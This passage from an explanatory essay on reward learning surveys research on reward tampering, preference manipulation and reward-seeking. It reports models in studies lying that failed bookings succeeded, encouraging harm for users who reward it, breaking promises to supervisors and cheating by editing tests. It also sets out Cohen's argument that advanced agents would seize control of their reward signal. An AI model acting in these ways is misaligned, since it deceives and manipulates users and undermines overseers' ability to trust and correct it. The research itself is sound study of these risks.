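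But that method doesn't give people actual control over the robot, because it responds to what would have happened and not to what they decide. The paper therefore suggests an alternative that scores drinks only for attendees whom a human happens to check, according to whether their ID is valid. The robot can't influence who is checked or whether their ID is valid, and since it doesn't know whom the human will check, it has to treat everyone properly. Another method lets people replace the robot's reward function partway through. A correction cancels whatever the robot would gain under the new reward function by preparing for it, and makes up for what it loses under the old one, so the robot has no reason to cause or prevent the change. However, the correction isn't stable, because the robot would expect to lose nothing by deleting it.

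### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem with causal influence diagrams. These show an agent's actions, its rewards and everything that connects them, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing might affect another.

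They use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on the feedback that trains its reward function. In their example, a robot should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. It can also reach the settings and change them itself. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best policy would be for several kinds of agent:

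- A standard agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.
- An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, and foresees that the user would change it, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
- An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, but plans as if that function will never change, doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.
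- An agent that treats the user's wishes as a hidden fact goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what they are. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way.
- A counterfactual agent predicts what the user would have taught it if it had gone straight to the user and stayed there, and collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues call the last two approaches uninfluenceable, which they explain as meaning that the expected result of learning is the same whatever the agent does. This is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, but the difference is mostly in wording, because both approaches also meet the stricter definition of uninfluenceable. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* translates between the two frameworks and finds them informally equivalent, once the agent's observations are divided into evidence about the reward function and the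 events that function scores.

The diagrams show more precisely what an agent still has reason to do. For an agent that treats the user's wishes as a hidden fact, Everitt and colleagues assume that the user's feedback affects neither the outside world nor the reward directly, and that the user's wishes reveal nothing else about how the world works. Under those assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

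That reason can be enough to cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. The interrogation could pass every test for riggability, since the agent isn't pushing the user towards any particular answer. Likewise, a guarantee against rigging doesn't by itself give the office robot that picks up the papers to see how the owner reacts a reason to ask politely instead.

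Both approaches may also ignore real corrections. An agent with a wrong choice model may decide that a correction is uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may ignore one that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change. Such an agent wouldn't resist if people replaced the learning process with one that outputs the current reward function, so people would regain the ability to intervene. However, the agent wouldn't prepare for the change either.

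### Leading questions

Laidlaw and colleagues maintain that assistance games remove incentives for deception. For example, the robot could ask the owner neutrally whether the papers on the desk are rubbish, and get the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Or it could ask, "Shall I get rid of this rubbish for you?" A busy owner might then say yes 98 per cent of the time when the papers are rubbish, but also half the time when they aren't.

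| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing that the papers are rubbish | 66% | 84% |
| Score expected by a robot that takes the answer as final | 7.96 | 9.02 |
| True average score | 7.06 | 4.52 |

A robot that takes the owner's answer as final prefers the leading question, because a yes lets it clear the papers and count that as a success. A Bayesian robot that knows how the wording affects the answers gives less weight to a yes after the leading question. It expects 4.52 from that question and 7.06 from the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one. The leading question is worth less because its answer gives the robot less information about the papers, not because the robot has a rule against leading questions.

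This protection depends on the choice model being accurate. If the robot mistakenly believes that the friendlier wording makes people answer more carefully, it will ask the leading question and trust the reply. It wouldn't believe it was rigging the answer, but the owner would still lose the same papers. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises the related worry that if an agent really can influence the reward function, a prior that rules this out may make strange assumptions about the world, with unsafe results.

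The same commenter has a more basic objection. Suppose a learning process always concludes that the agent should maximise how much its human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable because the agent can't influence that conclusion, and uninfluenceable because it assigns the same reward function to every possible world. But the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that make them smile. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what its name implies, and that designers need further constraints to stop the agent from gaining reward by manipulating the teacher's mind.

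The objection is right about what the definition covers. Armstrong and colleagues' conditions govern how an agent arrives at a reward function, so an agent can meet them and still learn a bad one. Sensible reward functions can cause trouble too. Suppose a medical assistant correctly learns that an operation is worth 10 to a patient who consents and −20 to one who doesn't, while not operating is worth 0. It has nothing left to learn about the reward function, but it still has a reason to get the patient to say yes. If the reward function doesn't distinguish consent from giving in, the assistant may wear the patient down instead of explaining the benefits.

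*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" for a condition on the person instead of the learning process. The person's reward function must develop as it would have without the AI's influence, whatever policy the AI follows. An agent could meet Armstrong and colleagues' condition by accurately learning what someone wanted when they first met, but violate this one by later changing what that person wants.

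## When the preferences themselves change

Most of the methods described so far treat a person's preferences as a fixed reward function that the person already knows. But people are often still finding out what they like, as Alice was when she first saw a flight with a layover. Interacting with an agent can also change what they like, in which case the agent is measuring preferences it helped to produce.

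### Helping someone who is still finding out

Suppose a robot rearranges someone's desk while they try out different layouts. If they ask for the same layout three days in a row, the robot will infer, if it uses the Boltzmann rule, that they probably like that layout best, even though they may have tried only one other.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a slot-machine game like the one in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, where neither player knows the odds at first. In each round, the person asks for a machine, and the robot plays that one or another. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot can learn about the payouts only from what the person asks for next.

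If the person already knew which machine was best and asked for it most often, the robot could simply play whichever machine they had requested most. Its total expected loss would stay finite however long they played. If the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. For example, if an old desk layout gives someone a good day half the time and a new one would do so 70 per cent of the time, their first day with the new layout still has a 30 per cent chance of being bad. If it is bad, someone who goes only by results so far would return to the old layout for good, and a robot that follows their most frequent request would soon settle on it too.

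Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person asks most often for whichever machine has the best average payout so far. The robot makes the person retry every machine, but less and less often, and otherwise chooses the machine they request most often. The share of rounds they spend on worse machines then falls towards zero, although the robot never sees a payout.

To do better, the robot needs requests that carry enough information about which machine is best. A person who repeats a request after a win and switches at random after a loss plays badly alone, because they never settle on a machine. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last round paid, so it can play as well as if it saw the payouts itself. In simulations of 50 rounds, this person and the robot together earned on average 3.5 less than they would have by always playing the best machine. The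 best player alone earned 3.2 less. So a good player can be harder to help than a bad one whose requests are easier to interpret.

The simulations used four machines that each paid 1 or nothing. Someone who knew the best machine would win about 40 over 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot's help added to the winnings of five kinds of simulated player:

| How the simulated person plays | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know the best machine |
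|---|---|---|
| Best machine so far, with a random pick 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A strategy designed to imitate human players | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning did worse than no robot at all. It presumably treated the person's experiments as mistakes and corrected them, which kept the person from learning. The exception weakens the argument, because it is the strategy meant to resemble real people, and no real people took part. Even a robot that accounted for learning reduced the first four players' winnings in 7 of 16 combinations when it had the wrong theory of how they learned.

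In another version, the robot chose in each round between playing a machine itself and letting the person choose. It learned to play machines at random first, then watch what the person picked, then play that machine. The person gave up some early winnings during the random plays but found out which machine to pick. The robot couldn't see the payouts, so it learned about the machines only from the person's picks.

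### Answers that the question creates

People's preferences can be less settled than the odds of a slot machine, which are the same whether or not anyone plays it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review sixty years of evidence that people often answer questions about which they have no fixed view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. People also respond differently to a treatment when its 90 per cent survival rate is described as a 10 per cent death rate. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind.

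An answer constructed in this way can also influence later ones. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other one and asks why they chose it. In the original study, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites later studies in which people later favoured the faces they had been falsely told they chose. It also cites work in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

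Wu tried the same trick on 50 people who were comparing AI responses, as annotators do for RLHF. Four times per person, the page that asked them to explain their choice showed the response they had rejected. They failed to object to 91 per cent of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". Real annotation software records the original click, so swaps like these don't corrupt training data. Failing to object doesn't prove that someone had no preference, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. But the results suggest that many people aren't firmly committed to such judgements.

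People still change their answers when the stakes are higher. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed most when some considerations favoured one patient and some favoured the other. An agent that chooses questions by information gain moves towards close calls like these, so its last questions may get the least stable answers.

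Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. The researchers ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. It would make sense to follow the later answer if the person had reconsidered and to ignore it if they were just tired, but an AI can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

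Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing for this by repeating and rewording questions, then giving less weight to inconsistent answers. In data they examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed, for 18.6 per cent of prompts, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. This shows how much the filter matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better, because a person who is torn over a hard question will also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it.

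### Which version of the person should judge?

In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues set out a formal model for people whose preferences change, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. It adds the person's state of mind, θ, to a Markov decision process. This covers anything that affects how they would score an event, including tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's action a can change both the outside world s and the person:

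P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all of these reward functions and how its actions will change the person. The AI has nothing left to learn, but its designer still has to decide which version of the person's reward function to use to score each step.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his usual self. The usual Bob scores each showing at −100 and each day without one at 10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at 100 and −100. Over five days, starting from his usual self, the totals are:

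| Whose judgement counts | What the AI maximises | Show them every day | Never show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Σ R_θ₀ | −500 | 50 |
| Bob on each day | Σ R_θₜ | 300 | 50 |
| Bob at the end | Σ R_θ_H | 500 | 50 |

An AI that goes by Bob's current judgement converts Bob, accepting −100 on the first day to collect 100 on each of the other four. This comes out ahead over any period of three days or more. Carroll and colleagues think this objective is the closest match to recommender systems that add up clicks over time. An AI that goes by Bob's final judgement would convert him even if it had only one day, because the converted Bob does the judging. They think standard RLHF most resembles this second objective, since annotators judge a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

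Going by Bob's initial judgement gives the result most people would want here, but only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had already been one when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep showing him the material. If something else then changed his mind, the AI would try to change it back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of a similar problem across whole populations, where a system tied strongly to people's past preferences suits them less and less as their circumstances change.

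Judging an AI's actions by a person's initial preferences can even give the AI a reason to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

Designers could instead limit how far ahead the AI plans. An AI that planned only two days ahead would leave Bob alone, because converting him would earn 0 by his current judgement and leaving him alone would earn 20. But some kinds of influence bring reward immediately and do their damage later. Clickbait gets an immediate click but gradually erodes readers' trust in a site, and an AI with a short horizon can't take that later loss into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

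A more cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition, so the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits objectionable influence in some example or is too cautious to be much use.

They then reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once it has energised her, she scores it at 100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though others would say that Diana also has a right to be left in peace. A formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might, but they doubt that designers could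 include everything that matters.

### Training on approval

Bob's AI had an accurate model of how its actions would change him. An AI trained by trial and error can learn to exploit people without such a model, because training reinforces whatever earns approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this with small language models that had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users gave the models' responses a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the models to produce more of what users liked.

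In one setting, the model tried to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users said they wanted to do these things.

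The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

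Adding safety data didn't solve the problem, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making them, which was harder to detect.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful behaviour could earn approval. The experiments therefore show that a model can find such behaviour through ordinary training when users reward it, but they don't show how often real users would reward it.

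More recent studies have used real people, though without training a model on their approval. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks.

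After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. By the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. The researchers found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

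Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a friendly manner is at its most appealing. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a developer who trained a model to be engaging could also make people more attached to it without meaning to.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some would probably have fit this pattern by chance, because the researchers sorted people by how their ratings changed over time. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one.

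Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) studied whether talking to an AI changes whom people turn to next. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes with whichever one they were randomly assigned. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Even among people who had originally preferred a human, those assigned to the AI were more likely to choose an AI for next time.

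The sizes of the groups imply that about 68 per cent of those assigned to the AI had asked for it, as had 62 per cent of those assigned to a human. Most of the gap therefore came from people who were less keen on AI after talking to a stranger, rather than from people won over by five minutes with an AI. A separate 28-day study with OpenAI provides better evidence of a shift towards AI. In that study, 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT every day, and their preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

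Even a lasting shift might not mean that the AI had changed what people value. In the shorter experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so some may have corrected a mistaken belief, as a gambler does when trying a new machine. Either explanation could account for people choosing an AI more often.

### Learning, shaping and manipulating

An agent learns a person's preferences when its beliefs about them become more accurate, without affecting how those preferences develop. It shapes the preferences when it changes how they develop, which Carroll and colleagues call influence. It manipulates the person if it changes their preferences or wins their approval by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, instead of offering reasons or experiences they can judge for themselves.

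An agent can manipulate people without changing what they want. The users of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant may have wanted the same flight throughout, and the assistant deceived them about whether they had it. Shaping someone's preferences doesn't require manipulation either, since Diana's trainer could tell her exactly what it is doing and why. Both differ from riggable learning, which needn't change the person at all.

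*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model behaves manipulatively and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Measuring only the changes in beliefs and decisions would miss failed attempts at manipulation and couldn't distinguish successful ones from honest persuasion.

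Researchers disagree about how much an AI should shape people's preferences. Chan and colleagues want the robot to show people options they wouldn't have tried, such as a desk layout that improves their posture. Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective would allow this only if no version of the person would be worse off by that version's own standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects the idea that people have stable preferences, independent of the interaction, for the AI to discover. On this view, designers should measure how a system affects the way people's preferences develop and decide which kinds of influence to allow.

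*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each individual wants instead of averaging over everyone, but warns that such a system could gradually move users towards wants that benefit somebody else commercially or politically. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system would appear to be serving the user's wishes. Williams and colleagues' model gives some reason to worry, since it used information about individual users to select which ones to harm.

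Limiting shaping also requires knowing how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to establish in practice. Randomised trials can estimate this for groups. Kirk and colleagues had a further 1,506 people talk to the AI only once and questioned them again a month later. After that single conversation, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship, so the effect in the main trial probably depended on repeated use. But the researchers didn't assign people at random between the two studies, and neither study included a group that never talked to the AI.

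## Testing what the reward signal stands for

An agent can learn about people's preferences only through signals such as answers, clicks and ratings. Agents in training often receive a single number, the reward, which should rise when they do what people want. An agent that maximises the reward has to work out whether it depends on what people want or only on the signal used to measure it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would test whether its reward depends on the outcome people want or on the signal itself, and would settle on the signal. Their argument explains how an agent could come to treat feedback as its goal, while Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show when an agent has a reason to tamper with that feedback.

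### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is never wrong, so the problem of measuring what people want doesn't arise. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent doesn't know in advance how its actions affect the reward, so it forms hypotheses. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number in the camera's image.

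As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. An agent that begins 99 per cent sure of the box hypothesis will still be 99 per cent sure after a million readings. Amin and Singh's maze had the same problem, since watching for longer could never reveal whether the second square was rewarding.

Cohen and Hutter describe a test in an article for The Conversation. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper 0.9, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent gets 0.9, because the computer passes on whatever the camera sees. That rules out the box hypothesis, so the agent does best to maximise the number the camera sees, regardless of the effect on the world.

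The wiring determines this result before the agent runs the test. The agent can change what the camera sees without changing the box, but it can't change its reward without changing the signal that carries it. This kind of test can therefore give evidence against the idea that reward depends on the box, but never against the idea that it depends on the signal. The agent learns how its reward reaches it, which its engineers already knew, but nothing about what people want.

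The test may still be worth running. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step from ordinary work, and would get 1 per step by holding up a card marked 1 if the camera hypothesis is right. Running the test once loses 0.1 of reward from missed work. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1 per cent chance, knowing the answer adds an expected 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each remaining step, so the test is worth running if more than 25 steps remain. If the agent gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, more than 250 million steps must remain. This calculation leaves out what people would do when they saw the card.

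### What the argument assumes

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

| Assumption | Step it supports | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | It thinks of both the box and the camera | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without working out its goal as it goes |
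| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It runs a test when the answer is worth the cost | Agents that designers deliberately build to plan differently (Cohen has designed one) |
| 3. It doesn't start out heavily biased towards the box | The camera hypothesis is plausible enough to test | Chess and other closed settings |
| 4. Testing costs little | The test is worth its cost | Agents with few possible actions, or that plan only a few steps ahead |
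| 5. Some available course of action would let the agent take control of its reward for good | It can secure the signal against interference | Settings that offer no such course of action |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | People can't stop it | Agents that aren't far enough ahead of people |

Chess shows how the third assumption can fail. "I get reward for winning" is a simple hypothesis. The alternative is that the agent is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and sends a reward when it registers a win. This is so much more complicated that a rational agent would never make a move to test it. But if an agent already has to understand computers and cameras for its work, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

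The first four assumptions lead only to an agent that tests its reward and then prefers the signal, and the last two are needed to conclude that this would end in catastrophe. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward would still gain by reducing that to one in ten million, and more energy and better defences would always help it do so. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for every available joule. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35 per cent.

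That figure is hard to check against experience. An agent too weak to stop people from switching it off would gain nothing by covering its camera. Cohen accepts this, and doubts that a moderately advanced agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. The good behaviour of weaker agents is therefore little evidence for or against the argument.

### Objections and replies

A developer could try to teach the agent that a covered camera doesn't count by covering it a few times in training and pressing a button to cancel the reward. But the agent can then revise the camera hypothesis so that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody presses the button, and this fits the new data as well as the box hypothesis does. Each exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated. Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether enough exceptions could lead an agent to dismiss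 the hypothesis without testing it, which would violate the third assumption.

The interviewers also ask why an agent capable of taking over the world wouldn't just edit its own memory to show a permanent 1. Cohen replies that people could still switch it off the next day, so it would have to secure its computer as well. Cohen also doesn't expect other advanced agents to be reliable guards, because they would have the same reason to secure their own rewards.

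Short planning horizons are a more promising way to avoid the problem. In the example with the card, an agent that counts only its next five rewards would gain at most 0.02 from a test that reduces its reward by 0.1. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as predicted. But people also want agents for long projects, and they would have to give up that use.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) questions whether training produces agents that care about reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses the reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both. An agent rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimizer only if it would skip the pizza to get the reward. One of Cohen's interviewers compares training to breeding from the best dog in each litter. The breeder's choices shape later generations,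 but the dogs never learn that anyone is choosing. Turner limits this argument about reward to methods such as PPO, which adjust an agent's policy directly without building a model of the world.

Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts finding out what earns points, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal. It can also interfere with that evidence. Cohen adds that an agent is unlikely to collect far more reward than any person could unless it tries to.

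Critics reply that an agent can use the score to learn a game without wanting points it gets by cheating, just as a monk may refuse a drug he is sure would feel better than meditation. Both sides accept that a capable agent could understand where its reward comes from. They disagree about whether it would act on that understanding, which is partly a question for experiments.

### Reward-seeking in language models

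In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research study the question in language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for some other purpose.

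In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, answered 4. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

A model can score highly without being a reward-seeker, because it may never represent the grader internally. The same is true of a model that reward hacks, meaning it exploits flaws in the grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without considering who scores the result.

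Usually the grader rewards what users and developers want, so a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that wants to help. More training data of the same kind can't separate the two, including the fresh comparisons that online RLHF collects. Højmark and colleagues therefore don't rely on the model's own exploration, and create cases where the grader rewards something different from what users and developers want.

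They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. They instead change the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They choose two equally good ways of writing code, such as building a list with a compact expression (a comprehension) or with a loop.
2. They have a language model write thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks. In these, the automated grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train one copy of the model on them.
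3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

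The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour. They also need to include the opposing party's preference. In early experiments, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others would agree. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leaders would want to follow the law, and used comprehensions. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users could likewise have assumed that users shared the grader's preference.

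### How the gap grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points while OpenAI was training it by reinforcement learning to be more capable. None had been through safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. With three coding habits and two directions for each of the six pairs, they needed to train 36 copies of each version, or 144 in all.

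Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version of the model to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, that gap should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some other tasks, including a set of longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent, and the researchers don't know why.

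Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

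| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. Taken alone, the 9 per cent would make the model look trustworthy, when it had only learned something new about the grader. The documents described situations similar to this test, which may have made the belief easier to apply. But the same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify a regulatory report.

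### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, noting that the original model already favoured the grader and that this copy had moved towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable than whether a single gap is above or below zero.

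The next test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to please the grader. But a model can also cheat out of narrow habit, so nobody knew for certain how large a gap to expect.

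Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers also had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that it didn't recall the documents when it mattered.

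In published comments on the study, one commenter noted that the fictional leaders had oddly strict views about quotation marks, which a model may find easier to ignore than a grader's preference. This could inflate the gap in any one version, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew across versions, since every version saw the same documents. Another commenter asked whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to be suspicious of such documents. The researchers replied that it may fail with more capable models.

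The study also measures only behaviour. Other evidence comes from what models write and from their internal activity. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in writing in 30 to 32 per cent of cases but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, though mostly by altering habits of style and presentation. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so these findings support the measured gaps only indirectly.

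### Having a belief and looking for one

Højmark and colleagues supplied the model's beliefs about the grader, so their experiments show how a model acts on such beliefs but not whether it would make an effort to learn about the grader itself. The agent in the box-and-camera argument runs a test to find out, then acts on the result.

There is some evidence that language models take the first step too. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reported that, as training went on, some models considered more hypotheses about what was rewarded and searched for a grader. Searching for a grader falls well short of deliberately altering the reward signal to see what the reward follows.

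Like the answer to the office robot's question, information about the grader is worth having only if it could change what the model does. Such information could change the behavior of the late version of o3 far more often than that of the early one. If training makes models more sensitive to what the grader rewards, it probably also gives them more reason to investigate the grader.

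## When testing people is acceptable

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones, while two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect.

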